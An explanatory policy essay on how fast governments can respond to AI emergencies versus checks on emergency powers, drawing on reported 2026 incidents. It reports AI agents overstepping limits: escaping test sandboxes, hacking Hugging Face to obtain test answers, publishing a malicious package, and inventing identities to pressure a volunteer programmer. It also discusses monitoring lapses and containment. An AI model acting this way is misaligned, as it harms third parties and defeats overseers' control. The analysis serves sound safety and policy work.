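# Speed of response to AI emergencies versus safeguards against abuse of emergency powers

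## AI emergencies and emergency powers: what the terms mean

Suppose an AI company's security team calls a government official at 2 a.m. The team has found signs that one of the company's AI systems may be copying itself to outside servers, and the official must decide whether to order the data centre shut. If the team is right and the system is still mostly in one building, an immediate order might stop it from spreading. But if the alarm is false and comes from a fault in a log file, the order will needlessly knock out whatever else runs in that building, perhaps a bank's payments or a hospital's records. Another three hours of investigation would resolve much of the uncertainty, but by then the system may have copied itself to servers that the official has no power to shut down.

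An AI emergency is an incident involving an advanced AI system that threatens severe harm and may worsen before ordinary procedures can respond. A biased hiring system can do serious harm for years, but it is not an emergency in this sense because regulators and courts can deal with it at their usual pace. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes severe harm as at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. It also notes that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and infectious diseases. California's law on large AI developers, SB 53, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

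Most people would want the official who takes the call to have some power to act. They disagree about how much power to grant, what evidence to require, and who can check its use when the decision may take minutes and the facts may be secret.

### Three kinds of incident

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, assessed the United States government's readiness for three scenarios: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a model, and a user who bypasses a model's safeguards to build a biological weapon. The division is useful because a government can do quite different things in each case.

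Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Some published definitions are narrower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the United States Congress, has a far broader definition, which according to Carrier Management (2026) covers any risky action by a model that its developer did not intend. In July 2026, according to OpenAI, models it was testing escaped their sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. That would count as loss of control under the bill but probably not under the Safety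 Report's definition.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works to clarify these definitions. They drew 12 concrete scenarios from the works and sorted them into three bands by how much harm they involve and how hard that harm is to interrupt. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain; a "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, perhaps with great effort and expense; a "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction. Emergency powers are mostly for the middle band, since a deviation hardly needs them and nobody would be alive to use them after a strict loss of control. Early in an incident, however, nobody knows which band it belongs to. A working definition should therefore depend on two things the developer can find out fairly soon: whether anyone meant the system to do what it is doing, and whether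 the usual way of stopping it works.

Experts disagree about how likely the severe cases are. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence and not a probability. On autonomous replication, which the official's caller suspects, they had two studies with conflicting results. Their evidence covers models only up to mid-2025, so it is already old. They also argue that better evidence on the most dangerous behaviours may never be available before those behaviours occur, because no responsible researcher can stage them under realistic conditions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, cites a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what the researchers had presented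 as its own code and weights. At that time, models still failed at practical steps such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

Against a system out of control, the obvious first step is to order the developer to stop the model. If that fails, authorities can go after what the system runs on. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, ranks the options by how much else they would break:

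- Isolating one system, at most disrupting a single data centre. The 2 a.m. order belongs here, at the upper end.
- Shutting whole computing clusters or cloud regions, and cutting or dividing networks.
- Shutting down power and production. Gruetzemacher expects this to disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people, and would reserve it for a point at which humanity is about to lose control of its future.

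The middle option works only if the system depends on infrastructure that authorities can find and control, but a capable system may have spread to consumer devices. A shutdown also does not remove the system. Gruetzemacher separates containment from "threat neutralization", which means finding and eliminating what is left, and warns that if officials restore the machines before this is done, they may face the same emergency again.

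The theft of model weights calls for different measures. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. A thief gets the result of a hugely expensive training process for very little money, and can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The victim may not notice the theft, because the original stays in place. Cutting the data centre's network connection can stop the copying while it is still going on, but shutting the data centre afterwards does nothing about the stolen copy. The government can then warn other developers that the same thief may try them next. It can also trace the machines that hold the copy and seize or disable them, or press the state that shelters them to do so. Wasil and colleagues think the options after a theft are so poor that they would put most of the effort into prevention, including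 a security lockdown of the data centre and, if intelligence agencies see a theft coming, pre-emptive disruption of the attacker's cyber operations. In California, weight theft becomes a "critical safety incident" only once it results in death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that otherwise uses much the same wording, does not include that condition.

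In deliberate misuse, the danger comes from the user and the system does what it is asked, so there may be nothing unusual to see in the data centre. If people reach the model through its developer's servers, the developer can close the user's account, as companies already do when they catch users in criminal activity, or withdraw the model. A government can order either step and warn other firms the user might turn to. If the developer has published the weights, such an order achieves little, because anyone may already have a copy. Police and health authorities are then left with urgent but familiar work, such as finding the people involved and stopping the sale of the materials they need.

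One kind of incident can lead to another. In Wasil and colleagues' theft scenario, a foreign power runs the stolen model without adequate safeguards and loses control of it.

### Emergency power, and when a government gets it

An emergency power is legal authority for a government to do things in a crisis that it may not ordinarily do, or to act without following the usual procedure. Closing a private company's data centre could involve either. Ordinarily, an agency would need a law that permits the closure, and it would usually have to give the company notice and a hearing, or persuade a judge, first. An emergency power removes some of these requirements or postpones them.

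Pre-delegated authority is power that a legislature grants before an emergency happens. The law names an official, lists the actions that the official may take, and states the conditions for taking them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for example, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a covered incident had occurred. Such a law saves the most time once an emergency begins, but its drafters have to describe an incident that nobody has yet seen.

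If authority is given during the event, the official must first telephone a judge on call, ask the head of government for a declaration, or wait for the legislature to meet. Whoever gives permission can look at the facts known at the time and can refuse. This delays the response, perhaps by twenty minutes for a judge and several days for a legislature.

Officials may also act first, on doubtful authority or none, and seek approval afterwards. This differs from after-the-fact review, in which a court, legislature or inspector checks an action that has already begun. An order that needs approval fails without it, while one that is only open to review stands until it is overturned, so the people who object have to organise a challenge. A single law can combine several of these arrangements. For example, it might let an official acting alone close a data centre for a day but require a judge's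 consent for a longer closure.

### Preparedness is something else

Much of what would help officials respond to an AI emergency requires no new legal power, because it doesn't involve compelling anyone to act. Wasil and colleagues define AI emergency preparedness as the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats relating to AI, and many of the measures they list are administrative: a hotline staffed by people who can recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with employees of the leading developers, written plans for particular scenarios, and drills. The criteria in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) are also administrative: an emergency plan that covers AI, explicit coordination between agencies, exercises with AI scenarios since 2024, and reviews after incidents.

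Planning ahead can save a surprising amount of time. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers decide in advance how to escalate warnings, and practise doing so. Chatham House recommends drafting diplomatic agreements beforehand so that governments need not negotiate from scratch in a crisis. Preparedness is also easier to agree on than emergency powers. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) argued for readiness and a fast response while accepting that the Trump administration prefers innovation to restrictive regulation.

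Duties to report are a borderline case of emergency powers. The California law in AGORA's collection requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The duty is new law and binds companies, but it gives officials information without adding any right to stop the system.

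How much preparedness can achieve depends largely on whether the developer cooperates. Wasil and colleagues recommend that in the first 48 hours of a runaway acceleration in AI research, the government halt development of the dangerous system, secure its weights, and bring AI and national security experts together. To convene the experts, the government needs a good list of contacts. The other two steps require either the developer's consent or a legal power to override its refusal. An official who has that power may still lose hours finding out whom to call if they have never spoken to the people who run the data centre.

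### The two errors

One mistake is to act too late in a real emergency. An official waits for certainty, or for permission when everyone who could give it is asleep, and by then an order can no longer limit the harm.

The opposite error is to create a power that officials then use falsely, too widely or for too long. False use includes honest mistakes as well as invented emergencies. Officials use the power too widely if an order meant for one dangerous model also stops a competitor's model or silences a service that the government's critics rely on, and for too long if the order stays in force after the danger has passed. The extreme case is a power seizure, in which a person or small group gains or keeps control of a state by illegitimate means, including by stretching legal powers. An official who shuts the wrong data centre in good faith is not seizing power, though the same statute might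 be used in both cases.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its study of the three bands, warns that treating the bands as one risks both overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious crises. The full study adds that the first error may lead to the second, because false alarms may teach people to doubt the threat itself. An official who has shut down two data centres needlessly will find it much harder to order a third shutdown.

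AI makes a late response more dangerous because software is easy to copy, and a copy that gets out may be impossible to recall. Delay may also begin before anyone reports the emergency. Uuk and colleagues caution that in the most severe losses of control, people may be unable to detect the incident, trace it to its source or recover from it.

It also makes abuse easier to hide. The evidence for an AI emergency is technical, much of it sits inside one company, and a government may classify the rest, so few outsiders can tell whether an alarm is real or a pretext. The emergency also has no natural end. Gruetzemacher would keep each measure against a hostile system in place until people have verified that the threat is gone, which is sensible if the system may have left dormant copies on distant machines. But nobody can easily prove that no copy exists, and an official who only wants to keep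 the power can give the same reason for keeping it.

The value of what the government controls also matters. In the loss-of-control scenario of Wasil and colleagues, the response starts with a halt and securing the model weights in the first 48 hours. Over the next weeks to years, the United States probably nationalises AI development. They present the later steps as speculation about one way the government could respond, since senior policymakers would make the actual decisions. After nationalisation, whoever directs the national project would control the most capable AI in the country.

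## How fast an AI emergency unfolds and who can act in time

The official who gets the call at 2 a.m. comes into the incident late. Somebody had to notice the problem first, and the system may already have been at work for days. To see how much time a new legal power could save, it helps to split the response into four stages:

- Detection: someone notices that something is wrong.
- Attribution: investigators work out which system is responsible, and whose it is.
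- Decision: a person with the authority to act chooses what to do.
- Execution: staff carry out the decision and check that it worked.

Pre-delegated authority mostly shortens the decision, because the official no longer has to wait for a judge or a legislature. It can also shorten execution if the company would otherwise refuse or argue. It does very little to speed up detection and attribution, since an official cannot stop an incident nobody has reported or send an order to a company nobody has identified. The stages can overlap or repeat, because staff may stop a suspicious program before they know what it is and may have to decide again after a later discovery.

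In the summer of 2026 several organisations published dates for their own containment failures, so there are now real cases to measure.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability, and ran the test in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The models were working as agents, taking long series of actions on their own. They escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they inferred that it might hold the answers to the test. An outside review by the research institute METR found that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*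 (2026).

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on May 26, and at about that time an internal team saw some of what they were doing. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders investigated and linked the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. Late on July 4 the agents' heavy traffic knocked out an internal service, and the next day responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline, spent July 5 and 6 on repairs, and let the tests resume on July 7.

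The agents regained outside access at 00:06 UTC on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. They broke into Hugging Face on July 11. Once they could run code on one of its machines, they took under 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several groups of its servers. The last action Hugging Face could reconstruct came at 14:14 UTC on July 13, according to the company's timeline, which skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

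Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company detected the intrusion earlier that week, removed the attacker and reported the matter to law enforcement. It is not quite clear how long this took. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on the weekend of July 11, but the company's wording implies Monday the 13th at the earliest. Hugging Face's list of improvements includes an alert that reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend may well have delayed its response.

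On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research network. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

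### Where the time went

Detection took by far the longest. About 276 hours passed between the agents' first outside access on July 8 and the alert on July 19, and it took another five and a half hours to stop the first run. If an official had ordered a halt at the moment of the alert and OpenAI had obeyed at once, the episode would have been about 2 per cent shorter. The hours after the alert did matter, because the agents used them to take over more of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but an emergency power could not have shortened the eleven days before it.

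OpenAI traced the incident to its source about a day after its own alert, while Hugging Face needed at least a week and OpenAI's help to do so. Law enforcement had Hugging Face's report for part of that week, but the government could not have ordered the responsible company to stop because nobody knew which company it was. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, expect detection and attribution to get harder as more capable open-weight models spread. They recommend a common format for security alerts about AI agents and lasting identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure.

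Part of the delay in attribution may be easy to remove. Hugging Face had to make sense of more than 17,000 recorded actions, most of which had led nowhere. It first gave the logs to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an attacker from a defender submitting attack commands for analysis. The company switched to an open-weight model on its own machines and, by its own account, finished in hours work that would usually take days. Covino and colleagues want the federal government to arrange for agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to have access to the strongest models. This access would speed up emergency response without giving anyone the power to shut anything down.

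Shutting the models down took longer than the five and a half hours suggest. OpenAI had blocked new launches of the test by July 20, but it reported all work with that family of models shut down only on July 23, and it found one more saved version still in use on July 29. A government shutdown order would have run into the same problem, because a developer can only stop the copies it knows about, and large AI companies run many experiments at once. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt test runs across the whole company.

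The decision stage looks important if the timeline starts with the alert on June 27, but not if it starts eleven days later, on July 8, with the outside access that led to the break-in. Responders had detected the activity and traced it to the right test. The staff on call had all the authority they needed, and they judged that the run could continue. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

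A government shutdown power could have helped on June 27 only if an official had heard about the alert and taken the evidence more seriously than the engineers did. Covino and colleagues point out that no federal rule requires companies to report incidents involving internal models, and they think even the later break-in probably fell below the reporting thresholds in state law. Stopping that one run might not have been enough, since the agents found a new way out within three days of the repairs on July 5 and 6. OpenAI would probably have had to pause this whole line of testing until it had a better sandbox.

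The company has since changed its own rule for such decisions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default of June 27, when staff needed a reason to stop. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers the page. It estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate deserves some caution, because the company made it after it knew what to look for. The rule is also voluntary, so the company can drop it at any time.

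### What the government did

The public record of government action begins after the danger had largely passed. On July 23 a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Rozen 2026, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*). By then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for ten days and OpenAI had disabled the test. The FBI declined to comment (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Investigators may have done more with Hugging Face's report than they have made public. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint now that it knew the source of the attack.

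Congress responded within days with proposals and questions. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act that same month, according to a Reuters article posted by the Office of Representative Ted Lieu. On July 31 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. In their letter, which the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published, they complained that OpenAI apparently failed to detect and disrupt the activity in real time. Senator Josh Hawley opened another inquiry in September, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*. None of these accounts mentions an official ordering a halt to any activity.

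### Other failures that summer

OpenAI's disclosure led its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began its review on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and by July 24 had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had broken into the real systems of an outside organisation. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic notified the three organisations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

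In one of these incidents, a model published a harmful software package on a public registry, and the registry's security systems automatically removed it about an hour later. In that hour, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. Anthropic learned of the incident only through its July review, so it could not have alerted officials while the incident was happening.

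The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a few days later. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 test runs took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations between July 25 and July 28. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer programmer, who refused, to accept malicious code. On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began investigating within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. Although AISI is part of the government, it acted here as the operator of the test and used only its ordinary control over its own computers.

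| Operator | Unauthorised activity began | Operator noticed | Time until noticed | From noticing to the first stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 8 | July 19 | 11 days | 5.5 hours |
| Anthropic | April (earliest case) | July 23 | 12 to 16 weeks | the same day |
| AISI | July 25 | July 28 | up to 3 days | under an hour |

The OpenAI row starts with the outside access that led to the break-in. Measuring from May would give a longer delay but would also mean including the missed alerts. For Anthropic, the last column describes a general halt to testing, since the three intrusions had already ended.

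Meta also disclosed a case on August 5. Reuters (2026) reported that one of Meta's models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test after a testing partner mistakenly left internet access open. The partner, Irregular, had also worked with Anthropic. Two days later, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent a letter questioning whether Meta's real-time detection was adequate.

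All these cases come from tests in which the operators had deliberately removed safeguards, so they are a poor guide to how often models misbehave in ordinary use. They also leave out incidents nobody has noticed. CNAS (2026) argued in July that AI companies may lack the monitoring to catch their models doing real harm. If so, the true average delay before detection is longer than the table suggests. The cases do give a fair idea of who can act first. The operator, the victim, an automatic filter and a suspicious volunteer each stopped something before any outside official could have issued an order.

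### How long it takes to steal a model

When someone is stealing a model's weights, we can roughly calculate how much time there is to act. The time needed to copy a model over a network is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 13 minutes at ten gigabits (10 billion bits) per second, about 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second, and a little over nine days at ten megabits (10 million bits) per second. Storing each parameter in half a byte would halve these times, though it usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

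At the gigabit speed, a fast order to cut the connection could help a great deal. If the security team notices the theft after an hour, about 73 minutes remain to cut it off, and a copy with much of the model missing is far less useful to the thief than a complete one. The company can usually cut the connection itself and has strong reasons to. If the transfer takes only about ten minutes, even the company is likely to be too late unless an automatic system blocks it.

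Even a slow theft can finish before anyone detects it. If a thief had started copying such a model at ten megabits per second on July 8, when OpenAI's agents got out, the copy would have been complete on July 17, two days before the alert. Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights therefore helps only if someone checks the traffic more often than every nine days. The limit also does nothing to stop an employee from carrying the weights out, since a trillion bytes fits on a pocket-sized drive.

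Once a complete copy of a model is abroad, a domestic shutdown order does not reach it, because the order binds only the developer and the data centres inside the country. Shutting down the original may make things worse, because defenders could want the same model to find the weaknesses that the thief will use the copy to look for. The same reasoning applies to a system that has copied itself to a foreign server, although shutting down the original would then remove one source of further copies.

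### Incidents that leave no time for a telephone call

Some computer incidents have moved much faster than anything in the summer of 2026. On January 25, 2003, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) called Slammer attacked machines running Microsoft database software. David Moore and colleagues reconstructed its spread from network measurements and found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, before any government could have decided anything, the worm had reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines, at least 75,000 in all. Most of the owners who escaped had installed a fix that Microsoft had issued six months before. Network operators cleared the resulting congestion over the following hours by filtering out the worm's traffic.

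Slammer could spread so fast because it was only 376 bytes long. The trillion-byte model in the example is more than two billion times larger. If every copy of it found a new host and sent itself on at one gigabit per second, the number of copies would double every 2.2 hours and reach a thousand in about 22 hours. Slammer doubled ten times in roughly a minute and a half. A large model that copies itself would therefore leave responders some hours to act, at least on connections of that speed. But the model could also write and release a small attack program that spreads as fast as Slammer did.

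When an event unfolds in seconds, only decisions that people have already built into the system can help. On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. An inquiry by the two federal market regulators found that an automatic rule at a Chicago futures exchange had paused trading in one key contract for five seconds, and that prices steadied when trading resumed. The exchange had set the rule in advance, and no official took part on the day. OpenAI's plan to end tests when nobody answers a page is similar.

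### Must a government act within hours?

People who argue for fast emergency powers often start from how fast AI can act. In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Andrew Rubin, head of the security firm Illumio, said that an attack can now do its harm before an organisation can notice, investigate and react. Chris Krebs, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, asked company boards whether they could spot an AI operating inside their network and whether they could shut it down fast. Rubin sells security products, but the 13 hours at Hugging Face lend him some support. Both men, however, were talking about what companies should be able to do. A government would have to act within hours only if four things were true of the same incident.

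**Harm can grow within hours.** It did at Hugging Face, and the harmful package spread to 15 systems in one hour. The damage was limited. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was test solutions in five datasets, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A more capable system with a worse goal could do far more in 13 hours, so the mild outcomes of 2026 are not very reassuring. But plenty of dangerous activity is slower. AISI's agent had to wait for a human to approve its code, and a user who wants to build a biological weapon still has to obtain materials and do laboratory work.

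**Someone knows in time.** The claim is weakest here at present. The operators in the table took days or months to notice, and an official cannot know until someone tells the government. Better monitoring could change this quickly, which would strengthen the case for fast authority. If OpenAI's new system performs as the company expects, the gap between the first dangerous act and the first alert may shrink from days to minutes. A delay of several hours in the decision would then matter much more than it did in July.

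**The company cannot or will not act.** In each incident with a published timeline, the operator stopped the activity the day it recognised a serious problem. These incidents probably make the industry look better than it is, since a company that kept a dangerous system running for commercial reasons would be unlikely to publish a timeline. A willing company can also misjudge an alert, as happened on June 27, or it may lack control of the machines. In July the agents used accounts and computing services that belonged to other firms' customers. OpenAI had no right to shut those down and had to contact the firms. Contacting two or three firms is manageable, but if a system had spread to fifty cloud providers, a single official who could order all of them to act would save a lot of time.

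A government order to stop an AI system works only if the official knows whom to order and which machines to stop, the machines are within the law's reach, and the people who run them are able to comply. A government can make an American AI company hold back a product. In June 2026 the Trump administration blocked the release of two Anthropic models over national security concerns and restored access several weeks later, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*. But that case involved a known company and no system outside its developer's control, so it is little evidence of whether officials could contain such a system. A ban on release would not have prevented OpenAI's incident either, because the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

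Most of the incidents in this section fail at least one of these tests. A completed theft of weights fails the fourth, because the copy is out of reach. Misuse of a model through the developer's servers fails the third, because the developer can normally close the user's account. An outbreak of a worm as fast as Slammer is over before anyone can decide how to respond. July's break-in at Hugging Face fails the second test and arguably the third.

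Three kinds of incident could pass all four:

- A system is out of control but still on its developer's machines, outside officials have good evidence of this, and the developer disputes it or refuses to stop. The official can order the halt or have someone else cut the power or the network.
- A system has spread to computers at several companies in countries that will cooperate, and it is still spreading. No single company can stop it, and most of them do not know that they are hosting it.
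- Thieves are in the middle of copying a model and the developer has lost control of its own network, or the thieves have help from inside. A network provider further along the line could still cut the connection, but may not do so at the request of a stranger.

Nobody knows how common these incidents would be. Purely as an illustration, if each condition held in half of the cases that met the ones before it, one serious incident in sixteen would meet all four. The conditions are not independent, since a system able to spread across many companies is harder for its developer to stop and more dangerous than one caught in a sandbox. The few incidents in which a fast government order makes the difference may well be among the worst, which is a reason to have the authority ready even if officials hardly ever need it.

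## Whether safeguards really cost speed

A government may seldom need to stop an AI system within hours, but if it keeps that authority ready, it has to decide which checks to attach. Many people assume that every check costs time, so that a country must choose between a fast response and a well-guarded one. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some emergencies move faster than ordinary legal procedure.
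2. Only the executive, meaning the head of government and the agencies below, can act in time.
3. Checks by courts, legislatures and other officials slow the executive down.
4. The delay does more harm than an unchecked executive would do by abusing its power.

The best-known defence of roughly this argument is by two American law professors, Posner and Vermeule (2003). In *Accommodating Emergencies*, they reject the "strict" view that constitutional rules apply in an emergency just as they do at other times. They prefer "accommodation", or relaxing the rules until the danger has passed. Posner (2013), in *Deference to the Executive in the United States After September 11*, argues that legislatures and courts should by default give the executive the benefit of the doubt, at least in the short term. He doesn't think the executive should be free of all constraint, and he adds that nobody else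 does either.

### Who can act in time

Some emergencies clearly move too fast for ordinary procedure. Posner points out that Congress cannot hold hearings and debate policy in the middle of a crisis, and that if it tries, members may vote on a bill they have not read. Even Goitein, a leading critic of emergency powers, accepts that Congress is sometimes too slow. Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* describes these powers as giving the president temporary leeway until the emergency passes or Congress has time to act.

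Goitein objects that presidents also use these powers when nothing is urgent. In 2019 President Trump declared a national emergency to pay for a border wall after Congress had refused the money, and said at the time, "I didn't need to do this." Under a 1976 law, such a declaration gives the president access to standby powers in 137 statutory provisions. The need for speed can justify an emergency power only while the situation is urgent, and the person who wants the power is a poor judge of whether it is.

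Posner argues that only the executive can respond because its hierarchy lets it decide quickly, it can keep secrets, and it commands people with training and experience in security. Judges lack that experience, and the government withholds information from them because it fears leaks. In an AI emergency, though, much of the expertise and most of the secret information would belong to the developer, so the executive would depend on the company almost as much as a judge depends on the executive.

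Elaine Scarry, a Harvard scholar who has written for decades about war and consent, argues that for fifty years governments have used speed as an excuse to set the law aside, and that September 11, 2001 tested that excuse. She compares two of the planes hijacked that day. American Airlines Flight 77 hit the Pentagon about 45 minutes after the hijackers took it over, and US air defences did not stop it. On United Airlines Flight 93, passengers learned by phone what had happened to other planes, discussed what to do, voted (by one caller's account), and attacked the hijackers, all within about half an hour.

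Her critics doubted both her account of the facts and the lesson she drew from them. Knight objected that nobody knew whether the passengers had entered the flight deck and so caused the crash. The 9/11 Commission later concluded that the hijackers were still at the controls and crashed the plane because the passengers were about to overcome them. Kahn argues in *Democracy Won't Help* that the case supports few general conclusions, since nobody had a chance to deliberate before the Oklahoma City bombing or the anthrax letters.

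Kahn is probably right about terrorism, but the AI incidents of 2026 look more like Flight 93, because the people closest to the trouble usually stopped it themselves. They could not have forced anyone else to act, though, and when that is necessary the orders will normally come from the executive. The executive need not also approve those orders, because a judge can approve or reject a shutdown without commanding any engineers, as long as the judge can follow the evidence.

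### What a check costs in minutes

Holmes (2009), in *In Case of Emergency*, questions whether rules get in the way of a good emergency response. His example comes from a hospital where his daughter lay in a coma. Before giving her blood, one nurse read the blood type from the bag and another read it from her chart; then they swapped and did it again. This took time she might have needed, but people in a hurry make mistakes, and the wrong blood can kill. Holmes argues that urgency is often a reason to follow a procedure, because people under pressure freeze, panic or focus on one danger and miss another.

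Holmes admits that some rules only do damage. He cites a five-step checklist, with steps such as washing hands, that cut bloodstream infections in Michigan's intensive care units by two thirds within three months. The checklist was a good safeguard, but a federal office then banned it under a badly designed consent rule, saying it violated the right of patients and staff to informed consent.

Scarry writes in *To paraphrase Dr Johnson* that "thinking and emergency action are deeply compatible." Much of the thinking happens beforehand. Hadfield (2011) explains in a review of Scarry's book *Thinking in an Emergency* that Scarry treats laws and protocols as habits that people deliberate about in advance, so that they are ready when there is no time to deliberate. A legislature that spends a year debating who may close a data centre has already done some of the thinking that an official would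 otherwise have to do during an emergency.

Posner replies that this works only when emergencies repeat. Nurses give thousands of transfusions, so a hospital can learn which rules save lives. In September 2001 the government knew almost nothing about the threat and had no protocol that fitted it. It had to write new rules quickly, and mostly in secret because terrorists gain from knowing how the government plans to catch them. Even if rules can bind a junior official, somebody at the top must be able to change them when they prove wrong.

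This is a good argument against fixing the whole response to an AI emergency in advance. It is much weaker against rules about who must sign an order, since two people can check that they are about to switch off the right building even if they have never seen a similar incident. Posner also concedes that the case for deference would be weaker after a second attack by al Qaeda, because the government would know more by then. AI incidents have begun to repeat. Four organisations disclosed similar failures in the summer of 2026, so officials can now plan for at least that kind.

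Whether a safeguard slows an emergency response depends mostly on when it applies. Some safeguards require an official to get a warrant, a vote or a second signature before acting. Others apply only after the official has given the order, or add so little work that they need not delay it. The delays below are rough estimates for a country that keeps people on call, and could easily be several times longer in one that does not.

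| Safeguard | Delay before the order takes effect |
|---|---|
| Second signature from an official on duty | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Warrant from a judge on call | 20 minutes to a few hours |
| Vote of the legislature | Several days |
| Notice to the company and a full hearing | Days to weeks |
| Short written record of the reasons | None to 5 minutes |
| Expiry date in the order | None |
| Report to the legislature within two days | None |
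| Court review after the order | None |
| Compensation for a mistaken shutdown | None |
| Personal liability of the official | None directly, but the official may hesitate |

Even a check that comes before the order may delay the response by less time than the check takes, because other work can go on at the same time. If engineers need 40 minutes to prepare a shutdown and a judge needs an hour to approve it, the judge adds only 20 minutes when both start at the same time. In July a judge could have considered an order during the hours OpenAI took to stop its first test run, without adding to the delay, provided that somebody had called early and could explain what was happening. Explaining it may be the hard part, because there may be little evidence in the first hour.

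Personal liability is harder to classify. It requires no waiting, but an official who could lose a house over a mistaken shutdown may wait for better evidence, and an hour spent that way delays the response as much as an hour spent looking for a judge. It would be safer to punish officials for lying about the evidence than for misreading it.

A second signature also achieves little if the first signer can overrule or dismiss the second. Posner's example is the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises presidents on what the law allows. In 2011 its head told President Obama that keeping American forces engaged in Libya would break the law on war powers. Obama relied instead on other officials, who disagreed. Posner concludes that the office helps presidents, who can publish its favourable opinions, more than it restrains them. For a shutdown order, the second signer should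 therefore be someone whose job does not depend on the first, such as a judge or an official with a fixed term.

### Acting first and answering later

If checks after the event take so little time, a government could rely on them alone. Gross (2003) comes close to proposing this in *Chaos and Rules*, with an "Extra-Legal Measures" model in which the law makes no exception for emergencies. An official who believes that the country is in grave danger may break the law, but must say so openly. The public or its representatives then decide whether to approve. They can, for example, pass an act of indemnity or let the official face trial.

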